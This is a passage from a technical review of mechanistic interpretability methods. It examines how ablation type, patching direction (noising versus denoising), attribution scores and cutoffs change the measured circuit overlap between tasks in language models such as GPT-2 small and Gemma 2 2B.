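| Resample, matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
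| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, and mean ablation about three times as much. The second column matters more for overlap, because if every replacement ranked the components in the same order, a researcher who kept the top 2 per cent would get the same circuit each time, however large the damage. A correlation of 0.59 is low enough that zero ablation and matched resampling could easily pick different components.

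The differences persist when researchers search for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges on IOI, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32 per cent less loss than those under matched resampling, 62 per cent less than those under mean ablation and 88 per cent less than those under random resampling. Li and Janson also compared the circuits they found with the IOI circuit that had been found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss than the hand-found one, while under the other ablation methods, circuits with fewer edges had 84 to 85 per cent less.

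They take this as a sign that the older replacements inflate the loss through spoofing. If so, a search that uses these replacements will keep some edges mainly because replacing those edges is disruptive, and such edges could appear in the circuits for many unrelated tasks. The argument depends on the hand-found circuit containing roughly the right components, and the circuit's uneven faithfulness scores are some reason to doubt that it does.

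The best constants for optimal ablation depend on which other edges are ablated, so a method like ACDC would have to find new ones for every circuit it considers. Li and Janson found this intractable for ACDC and for the gradient-based scores that most researchers use, and instead optimised the constants together with the choice of edges.

### Ten string-editing tasks under two replacements

Mondorf and colleagues measured circuit overlap between tasks under both zero and mean ablation, so their study directly tests how much the choice matters. Their 58-million-parameter model has a six-layer encoder, which processes the input, and a six-layer decoder, which generates the output.

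For each of the ten string-editing operations, they learned a mask, which is a set of on-off switches like those in Hanna and colleagues' formula. The mask has one switch for each individual activation that the attention and MLP modules produce, whereas the formula has one for each edge.

Training balances staying close to the full model's output against keeping few activations. The mask's values start between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust them, and gradually become zeros and ones. Each mask was trained on 16,000 examples of its operation.

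The overlaps already reported for these tasks come from mean ablation. Zero ablation gave a similar pattern across pairs. Circuits for operations on a single string again tended to overlap with one another more than circuits for operations on two strings did. The circuits were also about the same size as under mean ablation, and ranked almost the same by size.

Mondorf and colleagues found that the zero-ablation and mean-ablation circuits for the same operation contained notably different activations, especially for the single-string operations, whose circuits are small. Chance variation in training doesn't explain the differences, because with either ablation the method produced the same mask whatever the random seed, and five circuits for prepending one string to another were identical. Zero ablation gave less faithful circuits for the single-string operations, which may explain some of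 the differences, but they also appeared where the zero-ablation circuit was highly faithful.

Because the two circuits are similar in size but differ notably, each must have activations that the other lacks. The invented example instead predicts a larger zero-ablation circuit, made up of the mean-ablation circuit plus the constant suppliers, so constant signals can't be the whole explanation. Several sets of activations may each be able to perform the task, with the replacement values for everything else determining which set works best.

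Mondorf and colleagues' averaging method may also have narrowed the gap in size. They took each task's mean over that task's own prompts, so a signal like $t$ that identifies the operation survives ablation and shouldn't enter the circuits. But they also averaged over all token positions, which destroys signals that depend only on position. Reversing or shifting a string depends heavily on position, so components that supply positional information would have to stay in the circuit under both replacements. With a separate mean for each position, some of these components might have dropped out, and the operations' circuits could have overlapped less.

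In this model, the pattern of which tasks overlap more was therefore broadly similar across ablation methods, but the specific activations they shared differed. A researcher who wanted to edit the activations that two operations share, or to predict which ones an edit would disturb, would get a different list from each method. Comparing one operation's zero-ablation circuit with another's mean-ablation circuit would also mix differences between tasks with differences between methods.

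### ACDC on IOI: more edges and less agreement

In language models, the replacement can change the size of a circuit as well as its contents. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI in GPT-2 small with a fixed edge-deletion threshold of 0.00398. The runs differed only in the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer, which is arbitrary because the heads in a layer work in parallel.

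| | Resample, matched prompt | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the average circuit | 353 | 2,195 |
| Edges found in every run | 174 | 302 |
| Edges found in at least one run | 608 | 6,951 |
| Found in every run, as a share of those found in any | 29% | 4% |
| Found in every run, as a share of the average circuit | 49% | 14% |

Zero ablation gave circuits six times as large, with a stable core less than twice as large. The 29 and 4 per cent are the edges common to all runs as a share of the edges found in any run. They can't rise as the number of runs grows, and they aren't comparable with the pairwise figures in other papers. The counts imply at least four runs for zero ablation, because three circuits of this size with 302 edges in common couldn't cover 6,951 edges between them. Comparing the two columns assumes that they cover the same number of runs.

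The larger circuits are easy to explain. Zero ablation does more damage per edge, as it does per component in Li and Janson's results, so more edges exceed a fixed threshold. Keeping the threshold the same doesn't keep the test equally strict. (The heavier damage can also provoke more compensation from other components, which changes the scores again.)

The runs agreed less under zero ablation even though larger random circuits overlap more by chance, so greater density alone can't explain the result. ACDC deletes edges as it goes, and under zero ablation those deletions also remove constant signals, which may make each later decision depend more on the earlier ones. The test may also have kept many marginal edges, and different ones in each run. Chen and colleagues didn't match the two sets of circuits for size in this comparison, so it can't distinguish the effect of a less stable replacement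 from that of a looser cutoff. Raising the threshold under zero ablation until the circuits had about 353 edges would help separate the two.

Both effects also change the measured overlap between tasks, but in opposite directions. For two tasks with circuits as dense as these, the Jaccard overlap expected by chance would be about 0.005 under resampling and 0.035 under zero ablation, so zero ablation would raise the overlap between unrelated tasks. It would also lower the overlap between tasks that use the same mechanism, because its unstable edges would make even one task's circuit vary between runs. A single overlap figure doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

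### Different questions about the same task

Miller and colleagues argue that each replacement defines a different task, so none gives the one correct score. "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology," they write. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include whatever leads the model to produce a name at all, and mean ablation for those who want only the part that chooses between the names. They found that the hand-found IOI circuit had lower faithfulness under resample ablation than under mean ablation. The difference was clear when they ablated nodes but not statistically significant when they ablated edges.

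Li and Janson disagree, at least about measuring a component's importance. They ask how well the model could do without the component's information about the prompt, and they show that optimal ablation is the only replacement that measures exactly that. By this standard, any extra damage from zero ablation is spoofing, which is a measurement error. But part of the extra damage comes from removing constant signals, and a researcher who wants to know everything a task needs would count those signals as part of the mechanism. The disagreement is over whether a constant belongs in a circuit, and no experiment can settle that. The choice of prompts also still matters, because whether optimal ablation keeps $t$ depends on whether $D$ contains one task or both, as it does for mean ablation.

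There is a good case for zero ablation when testing whether a circuit can work alone, because resampling leaves every edge outside the circuit carrying activations from a very similar prompt. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) shows how much those activations can contribute. The method alternates pruning and retraining so that a model needs fewer edges for a behaviour, and it replaces each pruned edge's activation with the one from a matched corrupted prompt. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges.

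A model needs more than three edges to complete a sentence. The pruned edges still provide the grammar, the format and everything else the two prompts have in common, including during retraining. Senthil Kumar avoids zeros because they would make it hard to tell the effect of removing an important edge from the effect of an unfamiliar input, but lists as a limitation that the edge counts depend on the replacement values. Two such circuits could share no edges even if both tasks relied on the same constant signals.

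Zero ablation doesn't guarantee a complete circuit either, because the success metric may not detect what is missing. Chen and colleagues found an IOI circuit with only three edges that favours the right name on 86.7 per cent of prompts when everything else is set to zero. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. No part of this circuit establishes that a name should come next, but it still scores well because the score compares only the two names.

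The three-edge circuit may not even favor the right name in the usual way. With its query and key inputs set to zero, head 10.7 should attend equally to every position. Wang and colleagues had identified it as one of the heads that lower the logit of whatever they attend to, so it would lower the repeated name's logit more than the other name's. That would leave the right name ahead without any of the heads that normally suppress the repeated one. If this explanation is right, the three edges can do the task but are little evidence of how the full model does it, and finding them in another task's circuit would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

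### Comparing figures from different papers

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to cut nodes or edges, what value to put in, which token positions to change, whether to remove or restore the original signal, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They tabulated seven earlier papers, and no two made the same six choices. Overlap figures from different papers therefore reflect all of these differences in method.

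The 78 per cent overlap between IOI and Colored Objects comes from resampling attention heads with matched prompts, while the 20 to 30 per cent typical of the string-editing tasks comes from replacing single activations with each task's own mean. Because the methods differ, the gap between these figures can't show that naming a recipient and naming a colour are more alike than reversing a string and copying it. Matched resampling should exclude heads that only supply a constant signal, so they are unlikely to account for much of the 78 per cent. Heads that copy words from the prompt in many different tasks would still be included, because what they copy changes with the prompt.

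Bhaskar and colleagues also used resample ablation, so the edges shared by CodeLlama's two prompt styles probably include few whose only effect is to raise "True" and "False" together.

Researchers can learn more from a single study by measuring the same pair of tasks under several ablation methods while keeping the circuits the same size. If two tasks overlap under zero ablation but hardly at all under mean ablation, the shared components probably supply constants, and the overlap is weak evidence about how the tasks process their inputs. If the overlap disappears only under resampling, the corrupted prompts may have left the shared variable unchanged, which a different corruption would test. An overlap that persists under every method is harder to attribute to the choice of method. The reference set also matters, because a mean pooled over both tasks and a separate mean for each can produce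 different results, even though both are called "mean ablation".

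## Patching direction: removing a signal or restoring it

Zero, mean and resample ablation all start from a run on the clean prompt and remove a signal. Researchers can also start from a run on the corrupted prompt and restore the clean signal. The two procedures often identify different components for the same task, so the measured overlap between two tasks can depend on the choice of procedure.

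### Noising and denoising on the IOI prompts

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls removing a signal noising and restoring it denoising. In the clean indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, John gives the bag, so the answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives it, so the answer is "John". To noise an attention head, a researcher saves the head's output on the corrupted prompt, substitutes it for the head's output during a run on the clean prompt, and measures how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes.

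1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the head's output with the saved value and let the later layers recompute.
3. Measure how far the logit difference in favour of "Mary" falls.

To denoise the same head, the researcher saves its output on the clean prompt, inserts that into a run on the corrupted prompt, and measures how far the logit difference rises.

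Let $f(u,x)$ be the logit difference when the head outputs $u$ and the model is otherwise running on prompt $x$. If the head outputs $u$ on the clean prompt $x$ and $u'$ on the corrupted prompt $x'$, the two effects are

$$N = f(u,x)-f(u',x),\qquad D = f(u,x')-f(u',x')$$

Both compare the same two outputs of the head, but with the rest of the model in a different state. In noising, the rest is intact, so a large $N$ means that the behaviour depends on this head even then. In denoising, the rest is corrupted, so a large $D$ means that the head's clean output is enough to restore the behaviour by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, and they stress that neither implies the other.

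Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, a gap of 7. Noising a head lowers the clean difference from 3.5 to 2.8, a tenth of the gap, while denoising it raises the corrupted difference from −3.5 to 0, half the gap. If the researcher keeps every head that accounts for at least a fifth of the gap, the head is in the denoising circuit but not the noising circuit.

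The difference $N-D$ measures how much the head interacts with the rest of the network. It is zero if the head adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, positive if the head's effect depends on other components, and negative if other components can produce the same effect.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured one interaction of this kind in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. They changed an inhibition head and checked whether the effect of a later mover head's output changed as well. The median change was only 2.62 per cent of the effect's typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts also met their criteria for a small change. But they held the mover head's output fixed, and inhibition heads work mainly by changing where mover heads attend, which changes that output. The result suggests that the two heads' direct contributions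 nearly add up, and leaves open whether noising and denoising would agree about the inhibition head. (Kadu and colleagues call it exploratory, because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.)

In other cases the background matters a lot. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines models that judge whether a statement is true. The study changed the one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict, then re-measured the effect of other neurons. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B had an effect of −5.7 on the verdict in the intact model, which rose to +8.7 as the main signal was reversed, though some of the changes went beyond values that occur naturally. A researcher who keeps only neurons with a positive effect would exclude this one when testing the intact model but include it when testing with the signal reversed.

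### Early components and late ones

Denoising also favours components late in the network, because the value the researcher inserts comes from a clean run and already contains the results of all the steps that led to it.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the two words together. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head supplies just one of the two words, while restoring the neuron restores its response to both.

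Now suppose the model completes a second phrase with the same head and a different neuron. Excluding word embeddings, the overlap between the two circuits is 1/3 under noising and zero under denoising. Steps like copying the previous word are good candidates for sharing between tasks, and denoising one component at a time can miss them.

### A shared unit that neither direction reveals

In another invented network, task A's output is $s$ OR $a$, so it works if either unit has its clean value (1) rather than its corrupted value (0). Task B's output is $s$ AND $b$, so it needs both units to be clean. One column can stand for both $a$ and $b$ because they play the same part in the two tests.

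| Run | $s$ | $a$ or $b$ | Task A: $s$ OR $a$ | Task B: $s$ AND $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, $s$ noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, $a$ or $b$ noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, $s$ denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, $a$ or $b$ denoised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising $s$ or $a$ alone leaves task A's output at 1, so task A's noising circuit is empty. Noising $s$ or $b$ alone breaks task B, so its noising circuit is $\{s,b\}$, and the overlap between the two circuits is zero. Denoising $s$ or $a$ alone restores task A, so its denoising circuit is $\{s,a\}$. Denoising $s$ or $b$ alone does not restore task B, so its denoising circuit is empty and the overlap is again zero.

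Both tasks use $s$ throughout. If the researcher keeps every unit that has an effect in at least one direction, the circuits are $\{s,a\}$ and $\{s,b\}$, with an overlap of 1/3. With either test alone, the researcher would report that the tasks share nothing, and switching to the other test would appear to confirm it.

Patching can also err the other way and overstate sharing. Suppose that task A computes $g$ AND ($a_1$ OR $a_2$), and task B computes $g$ AND ($b_1$ OR $b_2$). Noising identifies only $g$ in each task, because noising one input to an OR leaves the other input to keep it true. The measured overlap is therefore 1, although the tasks share only one of five units. Adding denoising doesn't help, because restoring any single unit leaves the output at 0. Combining the two directions works for a single gate next to the output, but it can fail when one gate feeds into another.

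### The order of testing

ACDC keeps each rejected unit ablated while it tests the rest, which solves part of the problem with task A. Once it cuts either $s$ or $a$, the other becomes necessary, so the circuit is never empty.

Which unit stays in the circuit depends on which one the researcher tests first. If the researcher starts with $s$, corrupting it changes nothing, so the method removes it. Corrupting $a$ as well would then break the task, so $a$ stays. If the researcher starts with $a$, $s$ stays instead. Task B keeps both of its units in either order.

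| Procedure | Circuit for A | Circuit for B | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, one at a time | none | $s, b$ | 0 |
| Denoising, one at a time | $s, a$ | none | 0 |
| Either direction | $s, a$ | $s, b$ | 1/3 |
| Noising in sequence, $s$ first | $a$ | $s, b$ | 0 |
| Noising in sequence, $a$ first | $s$ | $s, b$ | 1/2 |

The overlap is therefore either zero or 1/2 depending on an arbitrary choice of order, and neither order gives the 1/3 found by listing every unit the tasks use. Denoising in sequence has the mirror-image problem, where task A keeps both units, task B keeps whichever of $s$ and $b$ comes second, and the overlap is again zero or 1/2.

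Task A's two sequential circuits are both perfectly faithful and contain one unit each, so neither faithfulness nor size can show which is better for a comparison with task B. This limits a remedy in *LAWFUL* (2026), which prunes a circuit in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result, to guard against an order that leaves the circuit needlessly large. When the results are the same size, it keeps the one that performs slightly better, a criterion unrelated to whether another task uses the same units.

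For a comparison between tasks, it would be more informative to run several orders for each task and report the range of overlaps.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses noising and denoising together to sort the edges of real circuits into three kinds, based on how the edges entering a node combine. In an AND gate, the node affects the output only if every edge carries its clean signal. In an OR gate, one clean edge is enough. In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes its own amount regardless of the others, so both noising and denoising identify it.

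They first checked this reasoning in a one-layer transformer with two heads, built so that the correct gate was known. With noising, every method they tried recovered the full AND and ADDER gates. On the OR gate, ACDC and the mask-learning method of Bhaskar and colleagues each kept only one of the two edges. Which edge remained depended on the search order for ACDC and on the mask's starting values for the mask-learning method. A gradient-based method kept neither edge, because it scored each one with the other still intact. With denoising, the results for AND and OR were swapped.

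For GPT-2 small, they extracted one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then sorted the edges as follows.

- Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates.
- Edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates.
- Edges found by both belong to ADDER gates.

With ACDC, the three kinds of edges were nearly equal in number. Noising misses the OR edges and denoising misses the AND edges, each about a third of the combined circuit, so the noising and denoising circuits for a single task have a Jaccard overlap of only about 1/3. The other two methods found far fewer OR edges, and the mask-learning method also found few AND edges, so its noising and denoising circuits should overlap more.

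The sorting requires the noising and denoising circuits to be about the same size, because a much larger noising circuit would contain ADDER edges that would be misclassified as AND edges. But if two circuits have exactly the same number of edges, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising in any network. The near-equality of AND and OR edges is therefore weak evidence about GPT-2, and only the ADDER share could have come out differently.

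That share may also be too high. In the example above, sequential noising of task A keeps one member of the OR gate, while denoising keeps both. The member that appears in both circuits would count as an ADDER edge.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the classification by removing one or two edges that enter the same node. On average, removing a second edge made little difference for AND gates but a large difference for ADDER gates, and removing a single OR edge had little effect. The groups therefore behave roughly as their names suggest, even if some edges are misclassified.

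They found that AND gates in ACDC's IOI circuit mostly combined edges from heads with different jobs, while OR gates almost always combined edges from heads with the same job, such as several heads that all signal a repeated name to one inhibition head. If two tasks use the same group of interchangeable heads but sequential noising keeps a different head for each, the measured overlap will be lower than the functional overlap.

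The usual faithfulness test would not reveal the missing OR edges. On IOI and two other tasks, combined circuits, found with both directions, were about as faithful as noising circuits of the same size, and denoising circuits were less faithful. Removing the circuit from the model did reveal the missing edges. Removing a combined circuit reduced task performance more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges.

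The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, using both directions reduced the average number of edges that differed between two runs by about 22 for ACDC and about 90 for the mask-learning method. Even if the combined ACDC circuits had been identical in every run, the single-direction circuits would have differed by only about 22 edges, which lowers the Jaccard overlap between two runs by about 2 percentage points. Interchangeable edges may therefore affect ACDC's overlaps much less in a large circuit than in a two-unit example.

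### When the two directions are the same experiment

The difference between noising and denoising depends on the corrupted prompt. Suppose a researcher uses pairs of prompts in which John and Mary swap roles, and includes each pair in both orders, so that each prompt serves once as the clean one. Inserting the "Mary gave" activation into the "John gave" run is noising if "John gave" is the clean prompt and denoising if "Mary gave" is. The run is the same in both cases, and a fall in the logit difference for one name is an equal rise for the other. Averaged over such a dataset, every head therefore has exactly the same noising and denoising score.

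Patching in both directions on a balanced set of swapped prompts is a single experiment, so agreement between the directions is not extra evidence. Replacing the second "John" with a third name avoids this, because the corrupted prompt then has no right answer and can't serve as a clean prompt. Chen, Yang and colleagues corrupted their IOI prompts this way, which allowed them to separate the two directions.

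In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether goals such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef were short-term or long-term. They denoised 160 pairs with the short-term prompt as the clean one, then repeated the experiment with the long-term prompt as the clean one. By the same reasoning, the second experiment is also noising for the first, so the paper accidentally compares denoising with noising.

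Patching the residual stream at the last token before layer 27 recovered 84.3 per cent of the logit difference in the first experiment and 79.7 per cent in the second, and the same five layers contributed most in both. The two patching directions therefore agreed closely in this comparison. Individual heads could still differ between directions, because the residual stream combines everything the model has computed at that position.

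### Both directions on one task, by patching and by gradients

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also compared noising and denoising, using 71 pairs of prompts that offer a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect. Its noising score was about 0.56 and exceeded its denoising score by 0.39, and attention in layer 21 showed the same pattern. The researchers call this difference the "redundancy gap" and read it as a sign of redundant encoding. By the logic of the gates, the gap suggests the opposite, because a component that the model needs but that can't restore the behaviour by itself resembles a member of an AND gate.

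They then repeated the comparison on the same prompts using gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each activation. Gradient-based estimates also have a direction, which depends on the prompt used to compute the gradient. Chen, Yang and colleagues use the clean prompt to estimate noising and the corrupted prompt to estimate denoising.

The invented tasks show why this matters. Smooth versions of the two gates are $s + a - sa$ for task A and $sb$ for task B. Their slopes with respect to $s$ are

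$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}(s+a-sa)=1-a,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s}(sb)=b$$

On the clean prompt, where every unit is 1, the slopes are 0 for task A and 1 for task B, so $s$ appears to matter only for B. The slopes are reversed on the corrupted prompt, so $s$ appears to matter only for A. The measured overlap is zero on both prompts, as it was with patching.

Some methods, such as EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) by Hanna and colleagues, average the slope over several points between the two prompts. If the units rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate, each has an average slope of 1/2 in its own task. Both circuits are then complete, and the overlap is 1/3.

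In the Qwen3 model, gradients and patching gave asymmetries in opposite directions. The gradient scores for attention in layers 20 to 24 were high under denoising and close to zero under noising, which made these layers appear sufficient but hardly necessary, whereas patching had shown them to be more necessary than sufficient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues present the two analyses as agreeing, and they largely do agree on which layers matter. But if patching is the standard, a researcher who used the gradient scores to decide whether layer 24 belongs to an AND or an OR gate would get the wrong answer.

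A difference between two gradient methods is weak evidence about the effect of patching direction. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which makes a single backward pass and replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to conserve total attribution from layer to layer. The two methods' circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The methods differ both in how they compute the signal and in where they evaluate it, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes to the low overlap. To isolate direction, a researcher would have to keep the method fixed and change only the prompt on which it takes the gradient.

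Patching studies can also confound the patching direction with the replacement value. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), for example, tests necessity by mean ablation and sufficiency by exchanging activations between singular and plural sentences. A component may pass one test and fail the other because of either difference.

### Sharing between tasks

The closest work to a two-direction measure of sharing comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove one ability from a model and keep the others. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extracts one circuit for the ability to be removed and another for an ability to be kept. It uses noising and denoising to label the gates, then turns both circuits into a logical formula. A solver searches for a set of units whose removal would break the first circuit and leave the second working. Units for which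 it can find no consistent answer are in conflict.

Conflict and overlap are different measures, as the invented tasks show. Removing task A while keeping B creates a conflict over $s$, because removing A requires removing both $s$ and $a$, but B needs $s$. Removing task B while keeping A creates no conflict, because the researcher can remove $b$ alone. The conflict measure is better for predicting the side effects of an edit because it distinguishes between these cases, whereas the Jaccard overlap is 1/3 in both.

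In tests on real tasks, where the aim was to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks while keeping another ability, between 32 and 44 per cent of units were in conflict. The share depended on whether the ability to keep was resolving pronouns, judging sentiment, recognising entailment or Boolean logic. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a related measure to follow conflicts during fine-tuning. They argue that simply intersecting two circuits gives biased results when components can substitute for one another.

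Both studies combine noising and denoising before comparing tasks, so neither shows how much the overlap would change between the two. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used denoising and left a comparison with noising to later work. So far, no published study appears to have measured overlap for the same pairs of tasks in each direction separately.

Most published overlap figures come from noising, including the 78 per cent between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. Either circuit may be missing heads that can stand in for one another. Their absence could raise or lower the 78 per cent, depending on whether the two tasks share them, and noising alone can't determine that.

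## Attribution scores and cutoffs

Most researchers score a model's components with gradients, because patching each one separately takes too long, and then keep the components whose scores pass a cutoff. The choice of score and the choice of cutoff both affect the measured overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the overlap between the circuit for addition and those for five other tasks is 0 when the circuits keep the top 1 per cent of components, 0.22 when they keep the top 5 per cent, and 0.74 when they keep the top 10 per cent.

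### Estimating all the effects at once

Resample-ablating the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input to $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$, the difference between the outputs of $u$ on the corrupted and clean prompts. If that change is small, its effect on the model's output is roughly the change multiplied by the slope of the output measure with respect to the input to $v$. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a score for every edge, which they call edge attribution patching (EAP):

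$$s_{uv} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial h_v}$$

Here $h_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L(x)$ is a measure such as the logit difference on the clean prompt $x$. The older version for nodes, from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, takes the slope on the corrupted prompt, so it estimates the effect of denoising.

Attribution scores only roughly estimate the effect of patching an edge. When Syed and colleagues patched edges one by one in a small model completing Python documentation, the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the real effects and tended to be about twice as large. EAP still recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

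*Attribution Patching* recommends using the method to generate hypotheses that real patching can then check. It argues that missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one. When circuits are compared between tasks, false positives matter as much as misses, because an unimportant edge that scores highly on both tasks counts as shared.

EAP also fails when the slope on the clean prompt is close to zero, as it was for one unit in the OR gate of the previous section. EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the slope over $m$ points between the two prompts. Li and Subramani score whole components instead of edges, and write it as

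$$s_c^{\text{IG}} = \big(a_c(x')-a_c(x)\big)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(e'+\tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

where $a_c$ is the output of component $c$, and $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. They use $m=5$.

The sum includes the corrupted prompt ($k=0$) but not the clean one. For the shared unit $s$ in the invented gates, the average slopes over these five points are 0.6 in the OR task and 0.4 in the AND task, rather than 1/2 each, so a cutoff of 0.5 would put $s$ in the OR circuit but not the AND circuit. With 20 points, the averages would be 0.525 and 0.475. Including the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one would swap the OR and AND values.

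Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the same activation difference by a modified slope:

$$s_c^{\text{RelP}} = \big(a_c(x)-a_c(x')\big)^\top\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{rep}}(x')}{\partial a_c}$$

$L_{\text{rep}}$ has the same value as $L$, but its backward pass treats attention patterns and normalisation scales as constants, replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, and halves the signal through the products inside MLP blocks.

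RelP holds attention patterns constant, so its scores for the IOI circuit's inhibition heads leave out their effect on where later heads attend. If two tasks share such heads, EAP-IG can detect the sharing while RelP misses much of it.

### Four kinds of cutoff

Researchers turn scores into a circuit in several ways.

- A minimum effect keeps every unit whose effect exceeds a fixed amount. ACDC uses this rule.
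- A top-K rule ranks the units and keeps the highest K per cent, or a fixed number. Syed and colleagues rank edges by absolute score and report results for every possible number.
- A sparsity penalty, used when training learns a mask, charges a price for each unit the mask keeps.
- A consensus rule extracts a circuit for each prompt separately and keeps the units that appear in at least P per cent of those circuits.

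For a mask $m$ with one switch per unit, the penalty enters the training objective roughly as

$$\min_m\;\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(M_m(x),M(x)\big)\big]+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

where $M_m$ is the model with the switched-off units ablated and $D$ is the distance between its output and the full model's. A unit is worth keeping if removing it would increase $D$ by more than $\lambda$. Using the same $\lambda$ for two tasks therefore works like a common minimum effect. Some methods instead adjust the penalty until the mask reaches a target size, as Bhaskar and colleagues do, and a common target works like a common K.

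A performance target can also determine the cutoff. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes sorting edges by score and using binary search to find the smallest set that reaches the target.

### Why the same cutoff can be unfair to both tasks

Suppose two tasks rank the components of a network identically, but the component ranked $r$ has an effect of $3/r$ on task A and $1/r$ on task B. A minimum effect of 0.1 keeps 30 components for A and 10 for B. B's circuit lies wholly inside A's, but their Jaccard overlap is only 0.33. The overlap stays near 0.33 at any other threshold because it depends only on the ratio of the two tasks' effect sizes.

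This can easily happen. A model's logit for the right answer may exceed its logit for the wrong one by 3.5 on one task and by 1 on another, and effects measured in logits are correspondingly smaller on the second task. Dividing each effect by the model's total score on the task would correct for this difference, but not for effects being spread over more components on one task than on another.

A top-K rule gives A and B identical circuits because it ignores scale, but it also makes circuits the same size even when the tasks need different numbers of components. Suppose task C needs 5 components, and task D needs 50, including C's 5, which are among D's highest-scoring. If the researcher keeps the top 20 for each, C's circuit has 15 components that it doesn't need, and D's lacks 30 that it does. The measured overlap then depends on C's 15 extra components. If they are noise, the two circuits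 share 5 of 35 components, an overlap of 0.14. If they are general-purpose components that also score highly on D, the overlap could be as high as 1.

An edge's score also depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging over prompts. An edge might raise the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lower it by 1 on the rest. It scores 1 and probably enters the circuit if the researcher takes absolute values first, but it scores 0 if the researcher averages first.

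### Six tasks and five cutoffs

Li and Subramani provide the most detailed evidence on how cutoffs affect overlap between tasks. They used addition, Boolean logic, IOI and three multiple-choice tasks: CopyColors, which asks for the colour of an object described in the prompt, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They ran 1,000 examples of each task through five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and scored either whole components (heads and MLP blocks) or single MLP neurons.

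For each example they kept the top K per cent of units, with K set to 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30. They then applied a consensus rule:

$$S_P=\Big\{c:\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{c\in C_i\}\ \ge\ P\Big\}$$

$C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, $n$ is the number of examples, and $S_P$ is the circuit for the task. K fixes the size of every $C_i$ but not of $S_P$, which is smaller when the top units vary across examples.

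The corrupted prompts define the tasks more narrowly than their names suggest. For the three multiple-choice tasks, Li and Subramani only reordered the answers, which changed the right answer's letter. The question stays the same, so the circuits should mostly match answers to letters rather than recall science. The two ARC circuits overlap by 0.76 to 0.96 at the component level when K is 10 and P is 50 per cent. Under RelP, CopyColors overlaps with ARC by 0.46 to 0.86, which Li and Subramani attribute to the shared format.

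### The peak in Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, for a total of 234 components. Li and Subramani list the average number of components that the addition circuit shares with the circuits for the other five tasks, and the average number found in only one circuit of each pair. The Jaccard overlaps below, for EAP-IG with P at 50 per cent, are approximate because they are calculated from those rounded averages. The last column uses the composition-matched null, with heads and MLP blocks as the two types.

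| K | Shared / addition only / other task only | Jaccard overlap | By chance, all components alike | By chance, matched on type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 / 2 / 1 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
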